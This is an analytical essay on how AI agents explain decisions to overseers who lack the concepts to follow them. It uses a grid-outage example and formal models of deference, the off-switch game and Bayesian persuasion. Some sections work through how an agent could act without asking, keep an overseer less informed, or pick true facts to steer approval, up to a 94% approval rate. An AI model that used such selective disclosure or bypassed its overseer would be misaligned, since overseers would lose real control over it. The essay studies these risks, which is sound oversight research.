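# Explaining a decision to an overseer who cannot follow it

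## What an agent must convey when it asks a person to decide

Some AI agents stop before a consequential step, ask a person (the overseer) for permission, and obey the answer. How much control this gives the overseer depends on how much of the situation they can understand, and they may know far less about it than the agent does. Engineers who report to managers and intelligence analysts who brief ministers have long had the same problem. It can be worse for an AI agent, because the agent can draw on more data and longer calculations than a human adviser.

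Suppose an agent runs a region's power grid. On a hot evening, it sends the duty manager a short message asking for approval to cut power to one district for twenty minutes because of a risk of voltage collapse. The manager is an experienced administrator but not an electrical engineer. They know that supply has to match demand, that overloaded lines fail, and what a power cut does to a district with a hospital, but they have never heard of voltage collapse. Their screen shows the voltage at 96% of its nominal value, which is normal according to the company manual, and shows that a neighbouring region has power to spare.

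The hazard is real. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into a power cut that hit an estimated 50 million people, describes voltage collapse as a progressive fall in voltage that continues until the system can no longer hold a stable level. It can take minutes, or only tens of seconds. Control rooms have also made the kind of cut that the agent proposes. In June 1994 a Cleveland utility, with three local generators out for maintenance, disconnected customers to avoid a collapse. In 2003 the operators there made no such cut, and the Task Force concluded that dropping 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before one critical line failed, could have averted the blackout. (The emergency in Ohio that afternoon was one of overloaded lines rather than unstable voltage, so it resembles the grid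 example in its remedy and not in its fault.)

### The query, and why agents ask

The agent's message is a query, which consists of a request for a decision and any description of the situation the agent includes. The description matters because the manager will usually see nothing else before answering.

Designers build agents to ask because they cannot list in advance everything an agent should avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from that difficulty. Its idealised agent plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds plausible, and hands the choice to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than it would. The mentor then picks the action, and that choice can depend on the entire history of actions and observations. Nobody in the model has to explain anything. The duty manager gets a few lines of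 text instead of that history.

Cohen and Hutter also point out that a mentor who watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one so complex that the mentor would never have stumbled into it alone. Asking for permission has the same weakness, because a manager who could never devise a harmful switching plan may well approve one.

Reliability requirements are a more practical reason to keep a person in the loop on power grids. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expected these requirements to keep human operators in charge for the foreseeable future, so they ran a competition for agents that warn the operator in advance when their confidence in their own proposed actions is low. Asking is also worth the delay partly because the overseer may know things the agent does not, such as that the hospital's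 backup generator is away for repair.

We assume throughout that the agent is honest and states only what it has good reason to believe. This rules out lying as the cause of a bad answer from the person, so a bad answer shows what explanation itself fails to convey.

### Four gaps between agent and overseer

To answer well, the manager needs the decision context, meaning the facts, concepts, options and likely consequences that bear on the question. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that drew on co-design workshops, sets out much the same requirement: sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. On the grid, this includes the alternatives (another district, a smaller cut, ten more minutes of waiting) and the harm a mistake in either direction could do. Removing too much demand can itself destabilise a grid,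 according to *Load Shedding*, a technical overview from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, so cutting is not automatically the safe choice.

An overseer can lack the context to make a decision for four reasons: they don't know the facts, they don't understand the concepts, there is too much reasoning to retrace, or they have too little time.

Missing facts are the simplest gap to close. The manager may not know that a transmission line failed half an hour ago, or that the only large generator nearby can give no more voltage support. An agent can supply each of these facts in one sentence, and an overseer with the right background can use it at once, provided they believe it. The operators at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron in 2003, lacked facts of this kind because their alarm system had failed at 14:14. A neighbouring utility telephoned about a tripped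 line at 14:32 and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarm of their own, and according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force they did not believe the reported line failures until 15:42.

Now suppose the agent adds that the reactive margin at the main substation has shrunk to 40 megavars. This may be the most important number of the evening, but the manager cannot use it. Ten more numbers like it would not help, because the manager lacks the concept behind them and would need to be taught it. The Task Force made a similar distinction between two groups of causes, "inadequate situational awareness" and "inadequate system understanding". FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90% of nominal, where most nearby systems set their floor at 95%. In May 2003 a neighbouring utility presented it with studies in which nine different pairs of failures would probably lead to voltage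 collapse across northeast Ohio. The investigators found no sign that those risks had been considered in the planning studies or operating protocols available to them. The parallel with the duty manager is loose, because FirstEnergy's engineers presumably knew what voltage collapse was, but they had not worked out their own exposure to it, and having the data changed little.

A grid engineer, unlike the manager, has all the necessary concepts but still cannot retrace how the agent reached its conclusion. To study voltage stability, the Task Force ran over 10,000 simulations on a model with more than 43,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and transformers meet. It also spent thousands of hours matching the model to the recorded state of the grid. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report on the blackout that struck Spain and Portugal on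 28 April 2025. A 49-member panel took almost eleven months to deliver it and blamed a combination of many interacting factors. (Voltages rose in that blackout, so the fault was not the one in the grid example.) If the agent sent the engineer every simulation file it had, the engineer would have more data but be no closer to following the reasoning.

The person also has limited time to decide. FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager at around 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, and the critical line failed at 16:05:57. That left about twenty-one minutes, during which the amount of demand they needed to drop kept growing. Time is short outside emergencies too. Marot and colleagues modelled the operator's attention as a budget that every alarm uses up, so a message about one problem leaves less attention for the next. Extra data makes the shortage worse, because someone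 has to read it.

The gaps partly overlap. With a free week, the duty manager could learn what a reactive margin is, so the trouble with concepts is partly a shortage of time, which an agent can ease by asking earlier. But an extra week would not enable one person to follow 10,000 simulations.

### Inferential distance

Inferential distance is a rough measure of the gap in concepts. It consists of the steps and concepts that a listener must acquire before a conclusion can make sense to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and human reasoning, set out the idea in his 2007 post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He claims that people systematically underestimate this distance, and he offers an argument for why.

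Humans evolved, he writes, in bands of at most 200 people with no writing. Members shared the same background knowledge and differed only in their private news. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why it is good to drink water. An explanation therefore needed at most one new concept. If someone made a claim with no visible support, the others could safely conclude that the speaker was lying or foolish, because nobody in the band had a body of learning that the rest had never heard of.

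Conclusions in modern disciplines can lie a hundred steps from common ground, but Yudkowsky thinks people still explain and listen as if the distance were short. In his account, the explainer goes back one step when two or more are needed, so the listener hears an unsupported claim and thinks the explainer is arrogant or mad. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist, trained to give simplicity great weight, finds this argument strong. Someone without that training hears a mildly interesting remark and wonders why the biologist is so sure.

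The evolutionary explanation is conjecture. The post offers no evidence on how such bands shared knowledge, and it seems doubtful that every member knew what the best tracker or healer knew. Yudkowsky also cites the illusion of transparency and the habit of modelling other minds on one's own, which could produce the same mistake without an evolutionary cause. The concept of inferential distance doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation, because it requires only that people's backgrounds differ. Experiments would have to test whether experts misjudge their listeners in this way.

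As with the news about the oasis, the grid agent reports a fact only it knows, that a collapse threatens in this district, and assumes the listener already knows everything else they need. Pointing out the gap in knowledge is risky too. Yudkowsky warns that a speaker who hints at being a dozen steps ahead will sound condescending, and a manager might find an agent condescending if it announces how much they would have to learn.

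### Counting the steps in the grid example

The manager already knows that voltage has a normal range, that supply must match demand, and that disconnecting a district lowers demand. The agent has concluded that disconnecting this district now is better than waiting. By one reasonable count, seven steps connect the manager's knowledge to that conclusion. The table lists each step with the objection a sensible manager could raise if the agent left that step out.

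| Missing step | Sensible objection from someone who lacks it |
|---|---|
| Motors, air conditioners and power lines draw reactive power as well as ordinary power, and the voltage holds only while there is enough of it | There is plenty of generation |
| Reactive power does not travel far, so it has to come from nearby | The next region has power to spare, so borrow some |
| As voltage falls, the local supply of reactive power shrinks and the need for it grows, so the fall feeds itself | The voltage is slipping slowly and we can watch it |
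| Below a critical voltage the system is unstable and the fall runs away | Wait, and cut the district if the reading gets really low |
| The critical voltage rises when a line or generator drops out, so a normal reading can hide a thin margin | 96% is normal |
| Operators must keep the grid able to withstand the next failure as well as its present state | The lights are on everywhere |
| Only a cut inside the area that is short of reactive power will relieve the shortage | Cut off somewhere without a hospital |

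The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated how a fall in voltage around Cleveland and Akron would feed itself: a 5% drop would reduce the reactive power supplied by capacitors and lines by about 330 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and increase transmission line losses by about 250. The combined 580 megavars would have used up most of the roughly 688 that the area's generators held in reserve. The Task Force also found that the critical voltage can rise above 95% of nominal, and concluded that the voltage reading alone is a poor guide to stability. The grid could therefore be in serious danger even at the manager's 96%. According to IEEE, the cut works because the grid needs less reactive power when less demand is connected, and this can stop the decline.

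Most of these steps depend on earlier ones. Someone who doesn't know what reactive power is cannot see why a fall in voltage would cause a further fall, and without that idea they cannot see why the critical voltage matters. An agent that leaves out a step has to assert everything after it without explaining why it is true.

Another writer might count five steps or ten, but either count is well past the single new concept that Yudkowsky allows for an easy explanation. The count also depends on who is explaining to whom. For a grid engineer the distance is about zero, and the short text that baffles the manager may be all the engineer needs. Even at a brisk two minutes a step, the manager's lesson would take fourteen minutes, two thirds of the time FirstEnergy had after its supervisor raised the alarm.

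### What makes the answer a decision

The manager's yes is meaningful only if the manager could have given a different answer, and would have done so if the relevant facts had been different.

Let *s* be the state of the grid, *m(s)* the message the agent sends in that state, and *a(m)* the manager's answer to a message. Suppose the cut is right in state *s* but wrong in state *s′*, perhaps because the agent, though honest, has overrated the danger. The manager's answer depends on the facts, as it should, only if *a(m(s))* differs from *a(m(s′))*.

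This can fail because the agent writes the same message, such as "risk of voltage collapse", in both states, so that even an expert couldn't tell them apart. It can also fail when the messages differ. For example, the agent might report a margin of 40 megavars in one state and 400 in the other, but the manager approves both times because neither figure means anything to them. The second case lacks absorption, which occurs when the overseer takes in a message well enough for it to change their decision in the right cases.

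Being free to answer either way doesn't ensure that a person's answer depends on the facts, or vice versa. A manager who tosses a coin could have answered otherwise, but the answer has nothing to do with the grid. A manager whose company requires approval whenever a red light shows gives answers that follow the facts to the extent that the light does, but isn't making a decision. Even without such a rule, a person who expects punishment for one of the two answers is less free to give it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability or retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

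A similar pair appears in the literature on human oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to being able to give a different answer and have it take effect. Epistemic access is close to what the manager needs for the answer to depend on the facts, but it covers only what a person knows. A manager who understands the situation perfectly but refuses every cut for fear of complaints would have epistemic access, yet no fact could change their answer. In that account, the fault would lie with the manager's intentions. The paper adds that different settings call for different levels of access and power, which seems right, since the manager needs to know less to approve a two-minute cut to a car park.

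There is some evidence that choice and knowledge affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight with intelligent decision support, participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Because participants reported how they felt and were not tested on what they knew, the study does not show whether people without a choice take in less or merely disown the result.

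An approval can rest on understanding, trust or checking, and people disagree about which is enough. A manager who understands has followed the seven steps and sees why the cut should come now. A manager who trusts approves because the agent's earlier proposals turned out well, or because competent people tested the agent, and would refuse an agent with a worse record. Checking relies on checkable claims, which the overseer can test without following the reasoning that produced them. For example, the manager could ring the power station and ask whether the generator has reached its limit. A single approval may mix all three. The manager might understand roughly why nearby power matters, make the phone call, and take the agent's word for the simulations.

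## Formal models of deferring to a person who knows less

An agent that asks a duty manager for approval replaces its judgement with the manager's. Whether this improves the outcome depends on what each knows and how much of the agent's knowledge reaches the manager. Researchers have used several mathematical models to work out when an agent should ask. Building such a model requires specifying exactly what the overseer sees, which makes it possible to check how far a safety guarantee depends on the overseer's understanding.

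### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will receive, after any action. The agent gives every model a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how cautious the agent is. The agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, and ignores the rest.

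It then compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A policy's value under a given world-model is the reward the agent expects from now on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's worst case is its lowest value under any of the retained models. The agent prefers the policy with the highest worst case, and that value is the agent's pessimistic value, *Y*.

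Suppose the grid agent has two world-models, a calm one with probability 0.7 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3, and β is 0.9, so it retains both. Waiting is worth 0.95 if the calm model is right and 0.3 if the dangerous one is. Cutting off the district is worth 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. Waiting has the higher average (0.755 against 0.74), but the agent prefers to cut off the district because the worst case is then 0.6, which is the value of *Y*, while the worst case for waiting is 0.3.

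At each step the agent also estimates what its mentor would achieve. It draws one world-model at random, according to the current probabilities, and in the same way draws one mentor-model, which is a guess at the mentor's policy. *X* is the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. *Z* is a positive random number, drawn afresh each time. The agent hands the decision to the mentor if

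*X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0.

If *X* is 0.9 in the grid example and *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% probability of asking. Since *Z* can be very small, the agent sometimes asks even when the mentor has only a slight advantage.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes.

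The mentor's policy takes the whole history as input, but Cohen and Hutter don't assume that the mentor uses any of it. They require only that the policy belong to the countable set of mentor-models, which can include the policy of a manager who looks at one voltage reading and ignores everything else.

The guarantee therefore holds for such a manager, but the reward it guarantees is much lower. Suppose that half of all hot evenings threaten a collapse, that the history always shows which ones, and that a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0.2. A manager who can read the history averages 1, while one who can't, and so refuses every cut, averages 0.6. An agent mentored by the second manager satisfies the guarantee by averaging 0.6.

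The agent may do better than that, since the guarantee is only a lower bound. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice the reward of the other. Their agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. That mentor, however, tries both actions. They also show that, as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do (given a technical condition on how hard this is to compute). If the manager refuses every cut for lack of understanding, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make one either, and 0.6 becomes the upper limit as well as the lower one.

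The query rule does adjust to a poor mentor in one way, because the agent updates its mentor-models on the answers it receives. As it learns that this manager's decisions don't depend on how dangerous the situation is, *X* falls and it asks less often. The exception is *Y* = 0, when every available policy has a worst case of no reward, and the agent asks however badly it expects the mentor to choose. These situations look most dangerous to the agent, and a manager may find them the hardest to understand.

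The agent's main safety property has a similar gap. For any event in a chosen complexity class that has never happened, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent won't be the first to cause it, but the mentor still might. Cohen and Hutter say the theorem prevents a catastrophe if we trust the mentor not to cause it. But a mentor who can't take in the history could cause one by accident.

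Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) give a more recent model with the same structure in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, an agent receives an input and chooses an action, which has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of these probabilities. It can ask a mentor, who answers with the action they would take for that input. Regret is the expected logarithm of the mentor's product minus that of the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm can make both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero, if what is safe for one input is probably safe for similar ones and the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm asks about unfamiliar inputs and otherwise relies on what it has learned.

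With this measure, too, the agent is only as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps, and an agent that matches them has no regret. Plaut and colleagues need the mentor's policy to be learnable, but a learnable policy can still be bad, since a manager who gives the same answer to every input is very easy to learn from.

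### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

In both of those models the mentor picks an action, but neither model represents what the agent knows and the mentor doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) focuses on that difference. It extends the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person who may switch it off. In the original game, a rational person who knows everything the agent knows will stop only harmful actions, so the agent never has a reason not to wait.

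The extended game has a set of possible states of the world, with a probability for each. The agent and the overseer each receive an observation that depends on the state, and neither sees the other's. The agent then chooses to act, to ask, or to switch itself off. If it asks, the overseer approves or refuses. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went through. A policy pair specifies what the agent does after each of its possible observations and how the overseer responds to a request after each of theirs. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal pair, which has the highest expected payoff.

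The main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants to delete some files, and their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the person knows which. To delete the files, the agent has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. The utilities of running the code are as follows.

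| Overseer's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails, at a cost of 1.

Suppose the agent always asks and can say nothing about the code. An overseer on version 1.0 expects an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. An overseer on version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and approves. The action goes through only in the two cells of the bottom row, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

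The agent could instead run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, while the overseer still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other policy pair does as well. The whole improvement comes from the top left cell, where an overseer who didn't know what code they had would have refused something useful. An agent that never asked would get only 1/2, so the overseer's knowledge is valuable too.

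This result holds even though the agent and the overseer want the same thing and the overseer reasons perfectly from what they know. The agent bypasses the overseer because it can't tell them what it has seen.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

The answer is simple when one party's observations are what Garber and colleagues call redundant, meaning that they give no information about the state beyond what the other party's observations provide. If the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always asks the overseer, and if the overseer's are redundant, there is one in which the agent never asks (Proposition 4.3). In both cases the better informed party can make the decision alone, even if it is far from knowing everything.

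Within the model, the duty manager's approval is useful only if they know something relevant that the agent doesn't, such as the news about the hospital's generator.

Between the two extremes, it is hard to predict how often the agent asks. Garber and colleagues construct a case where the agent asks less often when the overseer learns more, contrary to what one might expect (Proposition 4.9). In this case, the overseer's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B.

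| Overseer's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

An overseer who can see only the first digit of the version number approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The agent then does best by asking every time, for a payoff of 1. An overseer who can see the full number can approve code B on version 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0. This is valuable enough that the pair does best when the overseer's answers are tailored to code B, with the agent running code A without asking and asking only about code B. The payoff rises to 4/3.

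Taking information away from the agent can also make it ask less (Proposition 4.11). In another example, an agent that fixes bugs for a programmer asks unless there are many bugs. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. An institution that tried to keep an agent deferential by restricting its data, or by training its overseers, would therefore need to check the effect in its own case.

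### Full communication and one extra message

So far the agent has sent the overseer nothing but the question itself. Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages before anyone acts. If the agent has at least as many different messages as possible observations, it can report exactly what it saw, and there is an optimal policy pair in which it always asks (Corollary 5.6). In the File Deletion Game, two messages are enough. The agent reports "legacy" or "modern", the overseer approves only when the code matches the version, and the payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the best possible. By the same corollary, if the overseer can report everything they know to the agent, the agent doesn't need to ask.

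Allowing one extra message can make the optimal agent ask less (Proposition 5.7), though it can't lower the best achievable payoff, because the pair could always ignore it. The table below shows an example with three equally likely types of code and four equally likely types of machine. It adapts the paper's example by simplifying the probabilities and changing one column. By our check, the original numbers leave a tie between asking less and always asking, and the changed column breaks it.

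| Overseer's machine | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Each policy's total is the sum of the cells in which the code runs. If the agent always asks for approval but can't give the overseer any information, the overseer approves only on machine 4, for a total of 30. If the agent ran code Z without asking and still asked about the other two, the total would be 29 (9 from code Z and 20 from the other two on machine 4), so always asking is better.

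If the agent has two words to choose from, it does best to use them to tell X from Y, because confusing those two loses 10. The overseer can then approve X on machines 1 and 4, and Y on machines 2 and 4, which brings 15 each. No word is left for Z, so the agent runs it without asking, which adds 9 for a total of 39. If it also asked about Z, Z would have to share a word with X or Y, and the total would be at most 38. With a third word, the agent can name all three types, so it once again always asks, and the total is 43.

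When the agent has too few words to distinguish every case, it can sort cases by acting on some without asking. If code Z is very common and the payoffs are rescaled to match, one extra word takes the agent from always asking to almost never asking. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such examples are common in the real world. Still, the agent on the grid has only a few lines of text for a great many possible situations, so it is in the middle range where these reversals can occur, not at the extreme where the corollary applies.

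### If the overseer absorbs only some of the messages

The corollary also assumes that the overseer understands whatever the agent sends. The following calculation, which is ours rather than Garber and colleagues', drops that assumption for the File Deletion Game. The agent always asks and truthfully reports the type of code. The overseer understands the report with probability *q*. Otherwise they act as if the agent had said nothing, refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0.

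| Situation | Overseer absorbs the report | Overseer does not | Gain from absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code, version 1.0 | Approves, +3 | Refuses, 0 | 3 |
| Legacy code, version 2.0 | Refuses, 0 | Approves, −1 | 1 |
| Modern code, version 1.0 | Refuses, 0 | Refuses, 0 | 0 |
| Modern code, version 2.0 | Approves, +5 | Approves, +5 | 0 |

The four gains average 1, so always asking yields 1 + *q*. The rival policy, running legacy code without asking, yields 7/4 for any *q*, because the agent then consults the overseer only about modern code, where they answer correctly whether or not the explanation gets through. Always asking is therefore better only if *q* exceeds 3/4. An agent whose explanations get through two times out of three would serve this overseer better by running legacy code without asking.

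The table also shows why poor absorption can be hard to notice. An overseer who absorbs nothing still gives the right answer in half the situations and refuses as often as one who absorbs everything.

The threshold of 3/4 is specific to this payoff table. If the failure of legacy code on version 2.0 lowered the payoff by 3 instead of 1, the same steps would give a threshold of 1/2. Acting alone would be more harmful, so asking would be worthwhile even with an overseer who absorbs less.

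An overseer who misunderstands a report does worse than one who fails to absorb it and ignores it. If they take "legacy" for "modern" and the reverse, they approve exactly the wrong cases and the payoff is −3/2. Always asking then yields 2*q* − (3/2)(1 − *q*), which exceeds 7/4 only if *q* is above 13/14, or about 93%. The duty manager who reads 96% voltage as proof of safety is closer to misunderstanding the report than to ignoring it, since they draw a definite and mistaken conclusion from an accurate figure.

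Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a game may not capture everything the human cares about, so the optimal policy isn't necessarily the desirable one. A designer who wants people to keep control can require the agent to always ask, even when this lowers the payoff. In the original table, the loss is 3/4 − *q* per decision, which is a quarter of a point if half the messages get through and zero once three quarters do.

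Garber and colleagues examine one imperfect overseer, who infers nothing from the agent's decision to ask and ignores all communication from it. This corresponds to *q* = 0. They think such an overseer may be realistic, because in experiments people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps about each other. The reversals still occur with this overseer, so teaching the overseer more, or telling the agent less, can reduce asking. In some games the agent would gain by keeping the overseer less informed. They do not study an overseer who understands some messages and misses others.

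### What the models leave out

The assumption that most favours the agent is that it shares the overseer's payoffs. An agent with different aims might act alone for reasons unrelated to what it can explain, so the game shows only that good aims are not enough to make an agent ask before acting.

The game also lasts a single step, so the overseer can't ask a follow-up question or learn something from one query that would help with the next. A manager who hears about reactive power every week may understand the tenth message much better than the first, which would make early queries more valuable than they are in the game. The models of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues run over many steps, but in them the agent learns rather than the overseer, and both groups count it as a success when the agent stops asking.

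The game also has no penalty for asking questions. If each question loses *k* points, always asking in the File Deletion Game yields 1 + *q* − *k*, and the rival policy, which asks half the time, yields 7/4 − *k*/2. The threshold for *q* rises to 3/4 + *k*/2. When *k* is half a point, no overseer absorbs enough to make always asking worthwhile. In an emergency like the one in Ohio, waiting for an answer could do considerable harm.

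The most important assumption for our purposes is that the overseer knows what each message implies. In the model this holds because the optimal policy pair fixes the meaning of each message in advance. Garber and colleagues measure communication by the number of different messages available, and by that measure a text field has ample capacity, but the duty manager still can't tell what a margin in megavars implies. Of the four gaps between an agent and its overseer, the messages in the game close the gap in facts, and the gaps in concepts, reasoning and time are not part of the game.

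### An overseer who makes noisy choices

One way to model an imperfect human is to add errors to their choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, do this in a model where the human sends information to the robot. The information is a list of preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates the human's tastes from the list, then considers a new recipe. It can carry out the new recipe, keep to the old one, or defer to the human.

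The human compares the two recipes by their true worth to them plus a random error, whose size is σ. If the recipes are equally good, the choice is a coin toss. If one is much better, relative to σ, the human almost always picks it. Benavoli and colleagues derive when deferring is the robot's best option:

| | Robot is certain of the human's tastes | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Deferring is never worse than deciding | Deferring is always optimal |
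| Human makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the uncertainty and the errors |

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used a single best estimate of the human's tastes, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. A penalty for messages further reduces the benefit of deferring, and a robot that is certain of the human's tastes then stops deferring even to a human who makes no errors.

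In these results, as in the absorption calculation, the agent has less reason to ask a less reliable overseer. But σ and *q* describe different failings. The human in the signalling game knows their own tastes, which is the relevant knowledge, but applies it imperfectly. They err most often when the options are nearly equal, so their most common mistakes lose little. An overseer who fails to absorb a report lacks the relevant knowledge, and how often they fail does not depend on the stakes. In the File Deletion Game, an overseer who knew everything but chose noisily would go wrong more often over the loss of 1 than over the gain of 3. An overseer who misses the report always gets both wrong. Taking more care over the choice would help the first overseer but not the second, who would still not know which code the agent was about to run.

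## How a true summary can decide the answer

An overseer can answer wrongly even when they haven't missed or misread anything, because a short message leaves out most of the situation and the agent has to choose what to include. When that choice settles the overseer's answer, the agent is steering the overseer, whether or not it means to.

### Four findings and one fact

In our own example, the grid agent has studied a proposed power cut and reached one of four findings, all equally likely beforehand. Depending on the finding, the cut is worth +6, +2, −1 or −9, compared with 0 for refusing it. It might be worth +6 if it prevents an otherwise certain collapse, and −9 if it removes too much demand and destabilises the grid. The duty manager knows the four possible findings and their values, and shares the agent's goals. The manager hears the answer to one yes-or-no question, knows which question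 it answers, and approves the cut if the findings consistent with that answer have an average value above 0. Without a message, the manager refuses, because the average of all four values is −0.5.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a net gain? | +6 or +2, average +4: approve | −1 or −9, average −5: refuse | 2 |
| Is disaster ruled out? | +6, +2 or −1, average +2.33: approve | −9: refuse | 1.75 |
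| Is this the best case? | +6: approve | +2, −1 or −9, average −2.67: refuse | 1.5 |

Suppose the finding is +2. A manager approves if told that there is a net gain, but refuses if told that this is not the best case. If the finding is −1, the manager approves if told that disaster is ruled out, but refuses if told that there is no net gain. All four statements are true, and the manager reasons correctly from each.

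A yes-or-no question can divide four findings into two groups in seven ways. The manager approves the +6 under four of them, the +2 under four, the −1 under three and the −9 under none. Even the best finding can therefore be refused. If the question is whether the effect would be large, for better or worse, "yes" leaves +6 and −9, which average −1.5, so the manager refuses. Only the −9 gets the same decision under every question, because a loss of 9 outweighs the two gains combined.

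The manager in this example takes the question as given. If the agent picks the question after seeing the finding, a manager who knows the agent's habits can learn something from the choice. Suppose the manager knows the agent always reports the most favourable of the three facts in the table. When they hear only that disaster is ruled out, they can work out that the agent couldn't claim a net gain, so the finding must be −1, and they refuse. But to do this they must know what else the agent could have said, and a manager who has never heard of voltage collapse doesn't.

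### When a bare recommendation is enough

The agent could send only "approve" or "refuse", without the facts. If it recommends approving the +6 and +2 findings, and the manager trusts it, the payoff is 2. Full information would also give 2, since the manager would approve the same two findings.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove a general version of this (Proposition 1). In their economic model, a sender chooses what a receiver will learn, and the receiver then acts. Whatever messages the sender uses, each can be replaced with the name of the action it led to. The receiver still has good reason to follow the recommendation, because the recommended action was the best response to every message it replaces. The same actions follow in every state of the world, so the payoffs don't change.

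The equivalence fails when the manager knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the hospital's backup generator is away for repair, which makes the cut worse by 3 whatever the finding. The cut is now worth +3, −1, −4 or −12, depending on the finding. The agent doesn't know about the generator, so it still recommends approval in the first two cases. The manager can tell only that the cut is worth either +3 or −1, which averages +1, so they approve it in both cases, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If they had known the finding, they would have approved it only in the first case, for 0.75. The same problem arises if the manager's values differ from the agent's. If the manager gives more weight to harm in the district, the agent has based its recommendation on the wrong payoff table.

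Kamenica and Gentzkow say that Proposition 1 still holds when the receiver has private information. In our example, it holds only if a recommendation may contain a condition, such as "approve unless the hospital has no backup power". An agent can include that condition only if it has thought of the hospital. The same kind of private knowledge makes asking worthwhile in the off-switch game, so a recommendation without a condition may not be enough in the same cases where asking helps.

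### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full results. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence, and the model assumes she also convicts if they are equally likely. Before the investigation, both believe the probability of guilt is 30%.

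Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with a fully revealing one she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" result. A defendant with that result is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. Nobody has made a false statement, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. She is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

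An honest agent that valued approval for its own sake could do the same with the four findings. If it arranged for the manager to hear only whether disaster is ruled out, it would get approval on three evenings in four instead of two. It could get approval more often by using a test that the −9 passes seven times in nine and every other finding always passes. A manager who knew only that the test had been passed would gain nothing on average by approving rather than refusing, and so would be indifferent. If they approved whenever the test was passed, the agent would get approval on 94% of evenings.

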